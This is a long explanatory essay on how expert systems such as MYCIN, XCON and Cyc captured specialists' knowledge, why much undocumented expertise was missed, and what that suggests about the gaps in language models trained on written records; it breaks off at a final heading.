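# What expert systems teach about the undocumented expertise that language models miss

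## Expert systems, language models and expertise nobody wrote down

An expert system is a computer program that applies specialists' rules to cases in a narrow field, such as choosing an antibiotic or working out the structure of a molecule. Researchers built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s. Companies and governments invested heavily in them in the 1980s, but most of that business had collapsed by the early 1990s. Developers usually got the knowledge for a system by asking specialists, and much of what the specialists knew never got into the program.

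Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from the written record, meaning the text, code, images and data that are available for training a model or for it to look up. Nobody has to interview a physician to put medicine into a language model, and language models cover far more subjects than any expert system did. But a model that learns from records depends on what people happened to record. Undocumented expertise is know-how that is in no record a machine can learn from, whether or not anyone could write it down. The builders of expert systems struggled with it for some twenty years, and their difficulties are a reasonable first guess at where language models will fall short.

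### How an expert system works

Here is an invented rule of the kind a plumber might supply:

> IF the radiator is hot at the bottom, and the radiator is cold at the top,
> THEN there is strong evidence (0.8) of air inside it.

The number represents how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. A few hundred such rules, along with facts about boilers and pipes, make up the program's knowledge base. The other main part is the inference engine, which applies the rules to a case but contains no knowledge of heating itself. It compares each rule's conditions with the facts of the case and links rules into chains, so that one rule's conclusion can satisfy another's condition. For example, the rule above concludes that there is air in the radiator, which satisfies the condition of a second rule for opening the bleed valve.

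The chain can run in either direction. With forward chaining, the engine starts from what the householder has reported and adds every conclusion that follows. With backward chaining, it starts from a conclusion to test, finds the rules that would establish it, and asks the user about any conditions not yet known, such as whether the radiator is cold at the top. MYCIN, a medical program that became the prototype for many later systems, worked mainly backward, as *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* explains.

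A knowledge engineer questions experts and turns their answers into rules. The engineer interviews the plumber, drafts some rules, runs the program on test cases and takes the wrong answers back to him. Suppose the program recommends bleeding a radiator that the householder bled last week. The plumber objects at once that if the air is back within days, someone should look for a leak or corrosion. He didn't mention this in the interview because nobody had asked him about such a case. The engineer adds a condition to the rules, and they try again.

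### Rise and decline

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University, began the DENDRAL project in 1965 with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and others. The program proposed structures for unknown organic compounds from the readings of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks up a sample and measures the fragments. MYCIN grew out of DENDRAL in the early 1970s. A physician typed in a patient's details and laboratory results, and the program printed advice on the likely infection and the drugs to treat it. Bruce Buchanan, who had worked on both programs, reported in *Research on Expert Systems* (1981) that MYCIN contained 450 rules and another 500 to 1,000 individual facts.

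XCON was the commercial success that everyone cited. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed it for the Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, to turn customers' orders into complete specifications for the factory. Its first version had 480 rules, and the company boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, according to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*. Startups multiplied, Japan announced its Fifth Generation computing project, and the United States responded with its own public funding. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment at around $1 billion for 1985 alone.

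Some people in the field were uneasy while the money was still coming in. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), for example, wrote of "unrealistic expectations" in *Expert Systems*. Funding had largely stopped by the end of the decade because the programs were brittle outside their narrow fields and expensive to maintain. Rule processing survived as a feature of ordinary database software.

### Knowledge as power and as bottleneck

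Much early research in artificial intelligence aimed at powerful general methods of reasoning. DENDRAL persuaded Feigenbaum that a program's ability to solve problems came mainly from its specialist knowledge, and only secondarily from its inference method. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) wrote, "In the knowledge is the power." He argued partly that human beings, the best general problem-solvers known, are weak outside their own specialties. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert algebraist. Feigenbaum offered this view as a hypothesis from experience, but it became the field's guiding principle.

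If an expert system's power is in its knowledge, then progress depends on how fast people can supply that knowledge, and they supplied it slowly. Buchanan passed on an estimate of about two rules a week for one system, including time to find and correct errors, and thought MYCIN's pace was comparable. In a 1983 textbook passage that Shaw and Gaines (1996) quote at length in *Requirements Acquisition*, Frederick Hayes-Roth, Donald Waterman and Douglas Lenat described knowledge acquisition as "a bottleneck in the construction of expert systems". They attributed this partly to language. The knowledge engineer knows far less about the field than the expert does, and the words an expert uses with a novice are often too loose for solving problems, so the two must work out a better vocabulary together.

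The knowledge acquisition bottleneck is the claim that the difficulty of getting knowledge from experts was the main limit on expert systems. On a web page titled *Knowledge Acquisition*, Tom Gruber, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the problem in the 1980s, still gives it as the main reason they never became ubiquitous. The word "bottleneck" is a little misleading, though, because it suggests that the knowledge is already complete in the expert's head and only has to be extracted. Shaw and Gaines thought that much of what came out of sessions between expert and engineer had not existed in that form before. In their view, the two had built a model of the skill together, and it might look little like what went on in the expert's mind.

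### How a language model gets its knowledge

Senator describes language models as another way of capturing knowledge, far more extensive than coding it by hand, but uncurated and nearly impossible for a person to inspect because there is no list of rules to read.

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer collects an enormous body of text, cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, a procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable next time. Pharmacological knowledge makes it easier to predict the text of a pharmacology textbook, and over trillions of tokens the parameters come to hold a great deal of that knowledge.

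Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, reports that Claude Opus 5 was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, with no video or audio. The material came from web pages, licensed and private datasets, printed texts, text generated by other models, and the chats of users who had given permission. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* also reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, from a similar mix of sources.

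Post-training then shapes what the model does with all this. In some post-training, people compare answers to the same request and pick the better one, and the developer trains the model toward the kind of answer they pick. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions workers, engaged through outside platforms, who do this "preference selection". Other post-training uses tasks that a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Developers increasingly look to post-training for improvements, as heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* noted in its coverage of an international scientific assessment.

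So a language model can contain more than what people have written down. A rater who prefers one answer to another passes on a judgment without explaining it, and a model that makes thousands of attempts at checkable problems can find methods that no document describes. But raters usually see only the answer and never learn how the advice would have worked out, and few jobs produce results that can be checked automatically in seconds.

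Finally, a model can use any text it is given when someone uses it, such as instructions, attached files or search results. The software developer Simon Willison has published an example from the instructions that Anthropic gives Claude Opus 5. They include a notice about a suspension under export controls, and explain that these events happened after the model's training data ends and that it has no other knowledge of them. A hospital could supply its treatment protocols in the same way, if it has written them down.

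### Four reasons why know-how is missing

Language models have removed the bottleneck for anything that people had already written down. But Buchanan wrote in 1981 that specialized expertise includes, almost by definition, knowledge "not codified in print". A language model might lack a piece of know-how for at least four reasons.

The simplest reason a language model lacks some expertise is that nobody wrote it down. A plumber who has worked in one town for years knows which streets have the old pipes that clog, and would tell anyone who asked, but nobody has. A model also misses expertise in documents that its training data doesn't include. Anthropic's web crawler, for example, does not enter password-protected pages, where many organizations keep their working instructions.

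In other cases, experts cannot state what they know. Feigenbaum wrote of the expert, "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not put into words, and perhaps cannot. It is one part of undocumented expertise, and the part that the philosopher Michael Polanyi and the sociologist Harry Collins wrote about most.

Some know-how is bodily or perceptual. A plumber can feel through the wrench that an old valve is about to shear. He can put this into words ("stop when it goes soft"), but they help only someone who is holding the wrench and has already ruined a few valves.

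Some undocumented expertise belongs to a group and keeps changing. The night staff on a hospital ward know which doctors want to be called at three in the morning and which complaints turned out last winter to be worth taking seriously. No single nurse knows all of this. Newcomers learn it by working there, and a written version might be wrong within months.

These reasons overlap, and a skill can be missing for more than one of them, but separating them helps because their remedies differ. Someone could record the plumber's streets by asking a single question. For the valve, a machine would need something like a sense of touch and practice using it. For the ward, somebody would have to keep rewriting the notes.

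Some undocumented expertise can be written down. Feigenbaum's group showed this with PUFF, a program for interpreting breathing tests that they built with a lung specialist in San Francisco. It used 55 rules that were in no medical textbook. The knowledge engineers drew out the rules by working through 100 chosen cases with the specialist, who was sometimes surprised by the gaps and contradictions this revealed. On 150 new cases, the program's diagnoses agreed with an expert's about 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on how strict a match the group required. The work took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time.

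It was a favorable case because an instrument had already turned the patient's breath into numbers, so little depended on what the specialist saw or heard. Agreement with an expert also shows only that the program copied the expert well, not that either was right. But some of what went into those 55 rules had been the specialist's private knowledge, and outsiders working patiently from a stack of cases wrote it down in less than ten person-weeks.

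### A nurse and a risk score

Suppose a hospital program uses charts and laboratory results to compute each patient's risk of getting seriously worse in the next day. One man's score is low, but his nurse, who has twenty years' experience on wards like his, thinks he is getting worse and wants a doctor now.

The nurse is the practitioner, someone who regularly does the work and sees its results. The overseer is the person or body that must decide whether to act on the model's output. Here, the overseers are the doctor in charge that night and, less directly, the hospital that set the policy for using the scores. If the nurse treats the man as a high-risk patient, that is an override, a practitioner's decision to depart from a model's recommendation.

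She may have private information, something about the case that nobody gave the program and that it cannot infer. Perhaps the man's daughter has told her that he is never this quiet. Or she may have no extra fact she could name, but recognize a look that has come before trouble in other patients. Or a similar patient may have died last week and she now sees danger everywhere, in which case the score is the better guide. In each case she might tell the doctor the same thing over the telephone, "I don't like the look of him," and the doctor has to weigh that against a number.

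## How experts were questioned and what they left out

Knowledge engineers used interviews, observation and structured tasks to draw out what experts knew, a process called elicitation. Each technique brought out some kinds of know-how and missed others.

### From the first interview to the corrected program

Knowledge engineers usually read up on a field and then interviewed the expert. Interviews are good for learning the outline of a job, such as its vocabulary, the kinds of case that come up and what counts as an answer, but they are worse for detail. Vlaanderen (1990) pointed out in *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Expert Systems* that experts seldom have to explain their work to outsiders, and that they take a lot for granted even when they teach.

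A knowledge engineer also can't ask about something he has never heard of. In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, D'Agapeyeff described the practice of Expertech, a British company that sold software for building expert systems. He recalled a knowledge engineer who first learned of "blue widgets" from an expert's chance remark in the last stages of a project.

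It helps if the engineer already knows the field. In *Case research on knowledge acquisition*, Chan and Benbasat (1991) followed three projects, including a program on the law of negligence. A law professor met six times, for about 90 minutes each, with a knowledge engineer who had practiced law for ten years. The two often finished each other's sentences. The engineer could also suggest categories missing from the professor's published scheme, which listed inflammable substances as a cause of damage but not radioactivity. An engineer without legal training might have copied the scheme unchanged.

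In thinking aloud, the expert works through a case and says whatever comes to mind. The transcript shows the order in which he considered things, which he might tidy up if asked later, but it covers only the cases he was given. Ericsson and Simon (1980) reviewed the experiments in *Verbal Reports as Data* and found that people also tend to stop talking when the mental load is heavy. Those hard moments are often the ones a knowledge engineer most wants to hear about.

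Other techniques get at knowledge indirectly. For a card sort, the engineer might write each heating fault on a card and ask a plumber to sort the cards into piles and explain the piles. In a repertory grid, which knowledge engineers borrowed from the therapist George Kelly, the plumber compares a few faults at a time and says how some are alike and another is different. Each answer becomes a scale, for example from "affects one radiator" to "affects the whole house", and the plumber rates every fault on it. A program called ETS searched such ratings for patterns and turned them into rules.

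Nwana, Paton and colleagues (1991) write in *Facilitating the Development of Knowledge Based Systems* that the patterns were often spurious. If the plumber happened to rate every single-radiator fault as cheap to repair, such a program might infer that one implies the other. ETS also handled causes, procedures and strategy poorly. For example, a grid can show how the plumber tells faults apart, but not what he does first in a cold house.

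Burton, Shadbolt and others compared these techniques in experiments. Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow (1999) later reviewed the history and problems of this work in *The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods*. No technique was best for everything. Nwana and colleagues concluded from a 1987 study by Burton's group that a technique's success depends on the kind of knowledge sought, the task and the psychology of the expert. Sorting and grids mainly bring out facts and distinctions, while thinking aloud mainly brings out procedure. The literature gave engineers little guidance on when to use each technique, so someone who relied on only one could miss half of a job without noticing.

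D'Agapeyeff distrusted interviews as a source of rules unless the expert had something to react to. His company's engineers therefore tested their draft rules early, in front of the expert, and changed them on the spot. Most people find it easier to criticize a rule than to invent one. When the rules made an error in a new combination of circumstances, the expert might state, apparently without thinking, a rule involving factors the engineer had never heard of.

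Correction has a limit too, because it brings out only the know-how that some test case happens to call for. People also check their own half-finished results all the time and rarely mention it, and D'Agapeyeff found these checking rules harder to elicit than the rules that produce answers. (Fitting what the expert did say into the format of a rule lost something more.)

### Do people know their own reasons?

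A knowledge engineer who asks an expert why he reached a conclusion assumes that the expert knows the reason. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often don't. In one of their studies, 52 passersby in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

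In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Learning "ocean-moon", for example, made them more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of expected answers doubled from 10 to 20 percent. The students could still recall the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

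Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a judgment by working out what would plausibly cause it, much as an outsider would, rather than by looking back at how they made it. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a job applicant's file in which five details varied, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Some subjects read the file, rated the applicant and reported how each detail had affected their ratings. Others never saw the file and guessed what effect such details would have.

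The readers' reports and the outsiders' guesses were very similar, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. The readers accurately reported what had influenced their judgments of the applicant's intelligence (a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects), but the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate (0.98). The readers' reports on how likable, sympathetic or flexible she seemed were almost unrelated to what had actually influenced those judgments. This experiment is the most damaging one for anyone who relies on interviews, though critics who reanalyzed the data thought it showed that people do have some access to their reasons.

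Shoppers and students are not experts. The review's closest evidence on experts came from clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, who reported how much weight they gave to different test scores or financial indicators. Their reports partly matched their actual judgments. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that even this partial match arose because the psychologists and stockbrokers remembered rules from their training. If so, a knowledge engineer would get the most accurate explanations about rules that were already in textbooks.

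The 1977 paper also warrants caution because Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They admitted that some subjects might have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, a 1981 critique, called their review of earlier research selective and argued that cues about what the experimenters expected could explain their results.

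Ericsson and Simon replied with a theory that people can report what they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. A person who talks while working, or answers immediately afterward, is therefore mostly remembering, while someone who has to explain himself later, in general terms, or say what he would have done in other circumstances is mostly inferring. They thought most of the questions in the Nisbett and Wilson review required inference. For instance, a subject can't remember why he behaved differently from people in another group, because he never made that comparison.

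There is also evidence that people who talk as they work can describe what they are doing very accurately. In a card-sorting experiment that Dulany and O'Connell reanalyzed, subjects stated a rule on each trial before placing a card, and they put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

Under this theory, steps that a person has repeated many times become automatic and largely stop passing through short-term memory, so the person's report omits them. Ericsson and Simon accepted this, and quoted an older psychologist's remark that such a transcript is reliable only "for what it positively contains". Experts have had the most practice, so they presumably leave out the most. Feldon (2010), in *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?*, even found that researchers with varying amounts of expertise gave largely inaccurate explanations of how they had designed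 a simulated experiment and analyzed its data.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, and both give a knowledge engineer reason to ask about a case while the expert is working on it. A doctor on the telephone would probably learn more by asking the worried nurse what she is looking at than why she is worried.

### The sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, compared what people could do with what they could say. Their subjects managed a simulated sugar factory. Each round they chose how many workers to employ, saw how much sugar the factory produced, and tried to bring output to a target. They didn't know that the program used this equation:

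P(t) = 2 × W(t) − P(t−1)

P(t) is the new output in thousands of tons, W(t) is the new workforce in hundreds, and P(t−1) is the previous output. Both output and workforce run from 1 to 12. If the factory has just made 5,000 tons and the manager employs 800 workers, it makes 11,000 tons next (2 × 8 − 5 = 11). If he then keeps 800 workers, output falls back to 5,000. On about two-thirds of rounds, the program also moved the result up or down by one unit, which made the pattern harder to see.

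With practice, people got better at running the factory but no better at answering written questions about it. Those who ran it well tended to give worse answers than those who ran it badly. Many psychologists took this as evidence for two kinds of learning, one of which produces skill that people can't put into words. If so, a knowledge engineer might learn less from interviewing the best performer than from interviewing anyone else.

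Berry later helped to test a simpler explanation. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, pointed out that a good manager sees very little of the factory's behavior. Once output is at the target of 9,000 tons, 900 workers will keep it there, apart from the random shifts, so a good manager keeps seeing the same few results. A bad manager sees many more of the 144 possible combinations of workforce and previous output. The written questions covered the whole range, so bad managers were more likely to have seen the answers. One question, for example, was what would happen if output was 6,000 tons and the next workforce was 900.

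Buchner and colleagues had 38 students run the factory for two blocks of 30 rounds and then answer 12 questions, of which they got five right on average. As predicted, at least under some conditions, better managers met fewer different situations, and people who had met more situations answered more questions correctly. So in some cases good managers couldn't answer because they didn't know about situations they had avoided.

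This criticism undercuts the claim that skill and verbal knowledge work against each other, but it doesn't show that the good managers could have explained everything they did. Dienes and Berry (1997) reviewed the field and still held that people can learn to reach and hold a target without being able to describe freely how to make the decisions. The criticism also applies well beyond the laboratory. An operator who has kept a plant running smoothly for years may be able to say little about how it behaves when it is far out of control, because he has seldom seen it in that state.

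### Counting the steps that experts omit

Several research teams have tried to measure how much experts leave out when they explain a procedure. To get a complete list of steps for comparison, they usually used cognitive task analysis, a structured interview that covers each action and decision in turn.

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, videotaped three colorectal surgeons, all highly regarded teachers, as each taught a colonoscopy to a junior doctor. The researchers asked the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. The most thorough surgeon mentioned 61 percent of the essential steps but explained how to do only half of them. The other two explained how to do 30 and 26 percent. The three surgeons mentioned between 25 and 43 percent of the decisions, such as judging how hard one can push without causing harm.

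No published standard existed, so the list came from interviews in which a researcher reviewed the videotapes with the same three surgeons. One analyst did all of this in about 30 hours. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) had a stronger design because three additional surgeons helped establish its list. The procedure was a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening through the front of the neck into the airway. While teaching it, three experts left out an average of 51 percent of the actions and 73 percent of the decisions.

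A third study used a weaker standard. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked nine trauma surgeons to describe how to insert an emergency shunt in the femoral artery. Five had instruments and visual aids to hand, and the four who didn't omitted nearly 70 percent of the necessary decisions. But the descriptions were judged against the structured interview with a tenth surgeon, which an eleventh had approved, so the interview was almost bound to look more complete.

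Yates, Feldon and Clark, in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, present the 70 percent figure as a general fact about experts who describe complex tasks. The surgical studies are too small to support that generalization. Some of the apparent omissions may also be differences in practice, since a surgeon won't describe a step that only a colleague takes. Still, the gaps are large and recur across three procedures.

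The surgeons may have been able to state what they omitted. Sullivan and colleagues thought that years of practice had made the steps automatic, so that the surgeons had "literally lost access" to them. But their list of omitted steps includes obtaining the patient's consent and checking that the equipment works, which any surgeon can state. The surgeons also supplied much of the missing material once someone played them the tape and asked. In the 2014 study, prompting raised the share of steps that experts described from 44 to 66 percent.

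Every item on these lists is there because some surgeon eventually said it. The studies can therefore measure how much an expert leaves out of an ordinary explanation, but not the know-how that no surgeon could put into words.

### A weekend with 18 family doctors

Some developers found experts quite easy to question. In an early experiment, Expertech persuaded 18 general practitioners to spend a weekend recording how they diagnosed four routine but not trivial conditions. Once the doctors had specific rules in front of them, they could agree on draft knowledge bases. D'Agapeyeff thought that eliciting experts' knowledge could be simple, difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the expertise. He noted that researchers, including the psychologist Robert Hoffman in 1987, widely regarded it as extremely onerous.

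By then his company had experience of about 2,000 knowledge bases, some of them incomplete. One application, which helped a Finnish bank's branches decide on loans to farmers, had about 3,000 rules. He wrote that a confident expert with enough prompting "will exhaust any knowledge engineer".

D'Agapeyeff had software to sell, and said that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. The doctors' drafts were far from complete, and he reported no test of how well they diagnosed anyone. He also favored narrow tasks and willing experts, and conceded that some know-how was too intangible to program. But others had similar experiences. Nwana and colleagues cite a British survey in which developers did not regard getting knowledge out of the expert as a problem in itself, but found it hard to make sense of that knowledge afterward. The work with the lung specialist on PUFF had also gone quickly.

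These successes are compatible with the surgical studies. Surgeons left out half or more of a procedure when they explained it unaided, but experts produced many rules when they had a program's mistakes to correct. Experts seem able to supply much of what they omit from a first account if they are prompted well.

### Unable, unasked or unwilling

Experts may leave something out because they can't put it into words. This is most likely with the automatic steps that Ericsson and Simon described and with manual and visual skills. But an omission is only weak evidence that an expert can't explain something until someone has prompted the expert with real cases and, ideally, watched the work.

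Experts often left things out because nobody asked about them. The blue widgets are an example, and so are general rules that an expert thinks too obvious to mention. D'Agapeyeff found that pursuing the "blindingly obvious" could irritate experts but was sometimes vital. Developers also asked the wrong people, because managers liked to nominate somebody from head office, who might not know the tricks that practitioners used. In British coal mines, opening a dirty control unit could mean hauling the whole machine out of the mine for cleaning. People who knew conditions underground went to extreme lengths to keep dirt out of the units when looking for a fault, but staff at head office were less aware of this.

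Some experts also had reasons to keep quiet. In the early academic projects, the expert was part of the team and got credit in the published papers. Companies later built systems that were openly intended to replace their experts, at least in part, and Vlaanderen observed that no one could expect people to cooperate enthusiastically if they might lose their jobs or prestige. D'Agapeyeff said he had never met an expert who refused to share, but he wanted volunteers and thought a project would probably fail if management had forced the expert to take part.

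Embarrassment can have the same effect as fear. General practitioners with a full waiting room seemed to reach a diagnosis quickly, from very few signs, and then check whether it fitted. D'Agapeyeff suspected that most experts work this way but are at first reluctant to admit it. He also described a financial institution that had to apply fuller formalities, such as probate, to estates worth £5,000 or more. An expert there would treat an estate of £5,200 as though it were under the limit. The staff could have explained this to a colleague but had good reason to leave it out of the manual.

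## How rule bases were built and maintained, and why most were abandoned

After getting an answer from an expert, a knowledge engineer had to turn it into a rule that a program could apply. Someone then had to keep that rule correct for as long as the program was in use. Know-how captured in the interviews could be lost at either stage.

### The tetracycline rule

William Clancey, a computer scientist, joined the MYCIN project in January 1975. One of the program's simplest rules puzzled him:

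> IF the patient is less than 8 years old,
> THEN don't prescribe tetracycline.

MYCIN had a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled that he knew what all the words in the rule meant but couldn't see why it was correct. The rule exists because tetracycline settles in a young child's growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. MYCIN's rule contained only the child's age and the instruction not to prescribe, without the reasoning that connects them.

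For most children, following the rule is enough. But as Clancey (1983) pointed out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, a doctor who knows the reason for the rule also knows when to break it. If the infection might kill the child, discolored teeth may be acceptable. MYCIN couldn't make that comparison because nothing in the program connected the rule with teeth.

Clancey's other example is a form of meningitis caused by the fungus Coccidioides, which people normally caught in California's San Joaquin Valley. One year, freak winds blew the fungus to the San Francisco Bay Area, and people who hadn't been to the valley got the disease. A doctor who understands how the disease spreads can make sense of these cases, but MYCIN couldn't with the rules it had.

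Clancey discovered how much MYCIN's rules left out when he built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from those rules. When MYCIN asked a question, a user could type WHY to see the rule that needed the answer. MYCIN couldn't print a reason for the rule, since nobody had recorded one.

When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or did so slowly and tentatively. This was not simply carelessness, because an experienced doctor has no need to go through the intermediate steps, which are the same in nearly every case. Clancey doubted that one set of rules could serve both as efficient shortcuts and as a model of disease. He later added that spelling out when a rule applies also has a drawback, because the program must then prompt for more facts and may fail to use the rule where it would have helped.

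### Conditions that look alike

Another MYCIN rule linked alcoholism to two kinds of bacteria. It had five conditions: the infection is meningitis, the only evidence is circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. Only the last was evidence for the conclusion. The first three mainly determined the order in which the program investigated things, and the fourth stopped it from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic. The rule didn't mark these differences, so someone who reordered the conditions to tidy it up could change how the program conducted a consultation.

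The numbers were also ambiguous. In MYCIN's causal rules, a certainty factor (a number like the plumber's 0.8) often combined the strength of the evidence with the importance of considering a disease when choosing treatment. A doctor might therefore give a higher number to an unlikely infection that would be disastrous to miss, and a later reader could not separate the two judgments.

Clancey and colleagues eventually reorganized the rules into a new program, NEOMYCIN, which kept medical facts separate from the strategy for using them. They needed many hours with the people who had written the old rules, who were still available, to work out what those rules were for.

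### MYCIN against the specialists

MYCIN still gave good advice on the cases it was built for. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested it on ten difficult meningitis cases. The researchers included several of the program's developers, but a physician who didn't know its methods chose the cases. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow in the field, a resident and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added to these recommendations the treatment each patient had actually received.

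Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one, or that some came from a computer program. They counted a prescription as acceptable if it matched their own choice or was a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most evaluators, out of 10 | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable organism |
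|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings out of 80 ahead of the best faculty member. The patients' own doctors also missed nothing, but they did so by prescribing more drugs. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

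The evaluators also disagreed with one another. In one case, four prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted a second drug as well and rejected MYCIN's choice. Ten cases are too few to show that MYCIN was better than the specialists, but the test is good evidence that it performed about as well as they did. Yu and colleagues partly credited its thoroughness, since a rare disease stays in a program once someone has entered it.

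The written summaries made the test fair, but they also left out part of the job, because other people had already examined the patients and decided what to record. The test could not show how MYCIN would have done with a less skilled observer entering the findings.

MYCIN never entered routine care. Yu and colleagues had left open whether doctors would accept it, whether it would help patients, what it would cost and who would be legally responsible for its advice. According to Peter Jackson's textbook *Introduction to Expert Systems*, hospitals didn't use it because it covered only a small part of infectious disease, most hospitals couldn't afford the computing power, and doctors disliked typing answers to its questions. Only the first reason concerns getting knowledge from experts, and even there the main difficulty was the amount of work left to do.

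### Keeping XCON up to date

Digital used XCON every day, and the company's products kept changing. The version Carnegie Mellon delivered in 1980 had about 750 rules. By 1987 it had 6,200, and about half of them changed every year (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987, *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*), which is roughly 60 rules a week.

Some of this growth made up for what the first version lacked. Bobrow and colleagues sorted 2,500 rules that developers had added by 1986 according to their purpose. Somewhat under 40 percent made major refinements to the program's knowledge, and another 10 percent made small improvements to its output. About 35 percent covered additional types of computer, and the remaining 15 percent extended the program to new tasks such as laying out cables. Better interviews at the start might have supplied some of the rules in the first two groups, but could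 hardly have supplied the rest, which covered work that nobody had originally asked the program to do.

All this took more than 50 person-years. Digital nearly canceled the project three times because the prototype kept making mistakes and people expected an "expert" system to be expert from the first day. The company then had staff sort each complaint by whether the fault was in the description of a component, in a wrong or missing rule, or in the order itself, and made a particular person responsible for fixing each type.

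Polit's *R1 and Beyond* describes, from inside Digital, how the people who took over the program struggled at first. Most were engineers with no background in artificial intelligence, and none knew the programming language. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain the program alone. Its rules recorded how Digital's technical editors configured computers, but people still needed an apprenticeship to learn how to maintain those rules. Digital later gave its maintainers a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship with a group that built expert systems.

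Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. XCON was worth the cost to Digital, configuring over 97 percent of orders for VAX-11 computers. Its developers had expected rules to be easy to change because each one was a separate statement. But with thousands of rules affecting one another, changes became steadily harder, even though the program still performed well. Digital began rewriting it in a new language designed for maintenance.

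XCON was an extreme case. The knowledge in DENDRAL, the chemistry program, hardly changed, whereas programs that applied the law had to keep up with statutes that legislators amend at irregular intervals. Bench-Capon and Coenen, in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems* (1992), thought that this upkeep had limited the use of such programs. Small systems could also be easy to maintain. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, in *Expert systems in UK business*, reported that typical British projects took one person between three months and two years, and that maintaining them was far less onerous than maintaining large programs in COBOL, the standard business language of the day. They had deliberately chosen companies with interesting experience, so their sample probably leaves out some of the worst cases.

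### Cyc and common sense

Expert systems also failed outside their own subjects, where a person would have used common sense. Douglas Lenat, who co-wrote the 1983 textbook passage on the bottleneck, liked to say that a program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose a rusty car with measles. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, to write down the everyday knowledge that such programs lacked.

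Encyclopedias leave out most of this knowledge because their authors assume readers already have it. Lenat's team therefore took passages from encyclopedia articles and wrote down what a reader would have to know to understand them, such as that a person can't be in two places at once. They hoped this would also ease the bottleneck. They expected that once Cyc contained enough, a knowledge engineer could describe something new by copying the entry for something similar and changing a few details, and that eventually the program would learn by reading.

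The tetracycline problem was much larger in Cyc, because almost every piece of common sense has exceptions. For example, a table is solid to someone setting plates on it but mostly empty space to a physicist. The team divided the knowledge base into contexts so that a statement could be true in one but not in another. Someone then had to choose the context for each question or write rules for choosing it.

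In the mid-1980s, Lenat estimated that Cyc would take about 350 person-years to build. By the late 2010s, it had taken well over 1,000 and contained more than 20 million rules and other statements. It had found some business and government customers but had never reached the stage of learning mainly by reading. Language models now answer many of the everyday questions Cyc was meant for, without anyone having written rules for the models. Much of what authors leave unsaid must therefore be recoverable from how they write about other things. Cyc's difficulties are good evidence that writing down common sense one statement at a time is very slow, but they don't do much to show that machines can't have it.

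### What the builders counted as knowledge

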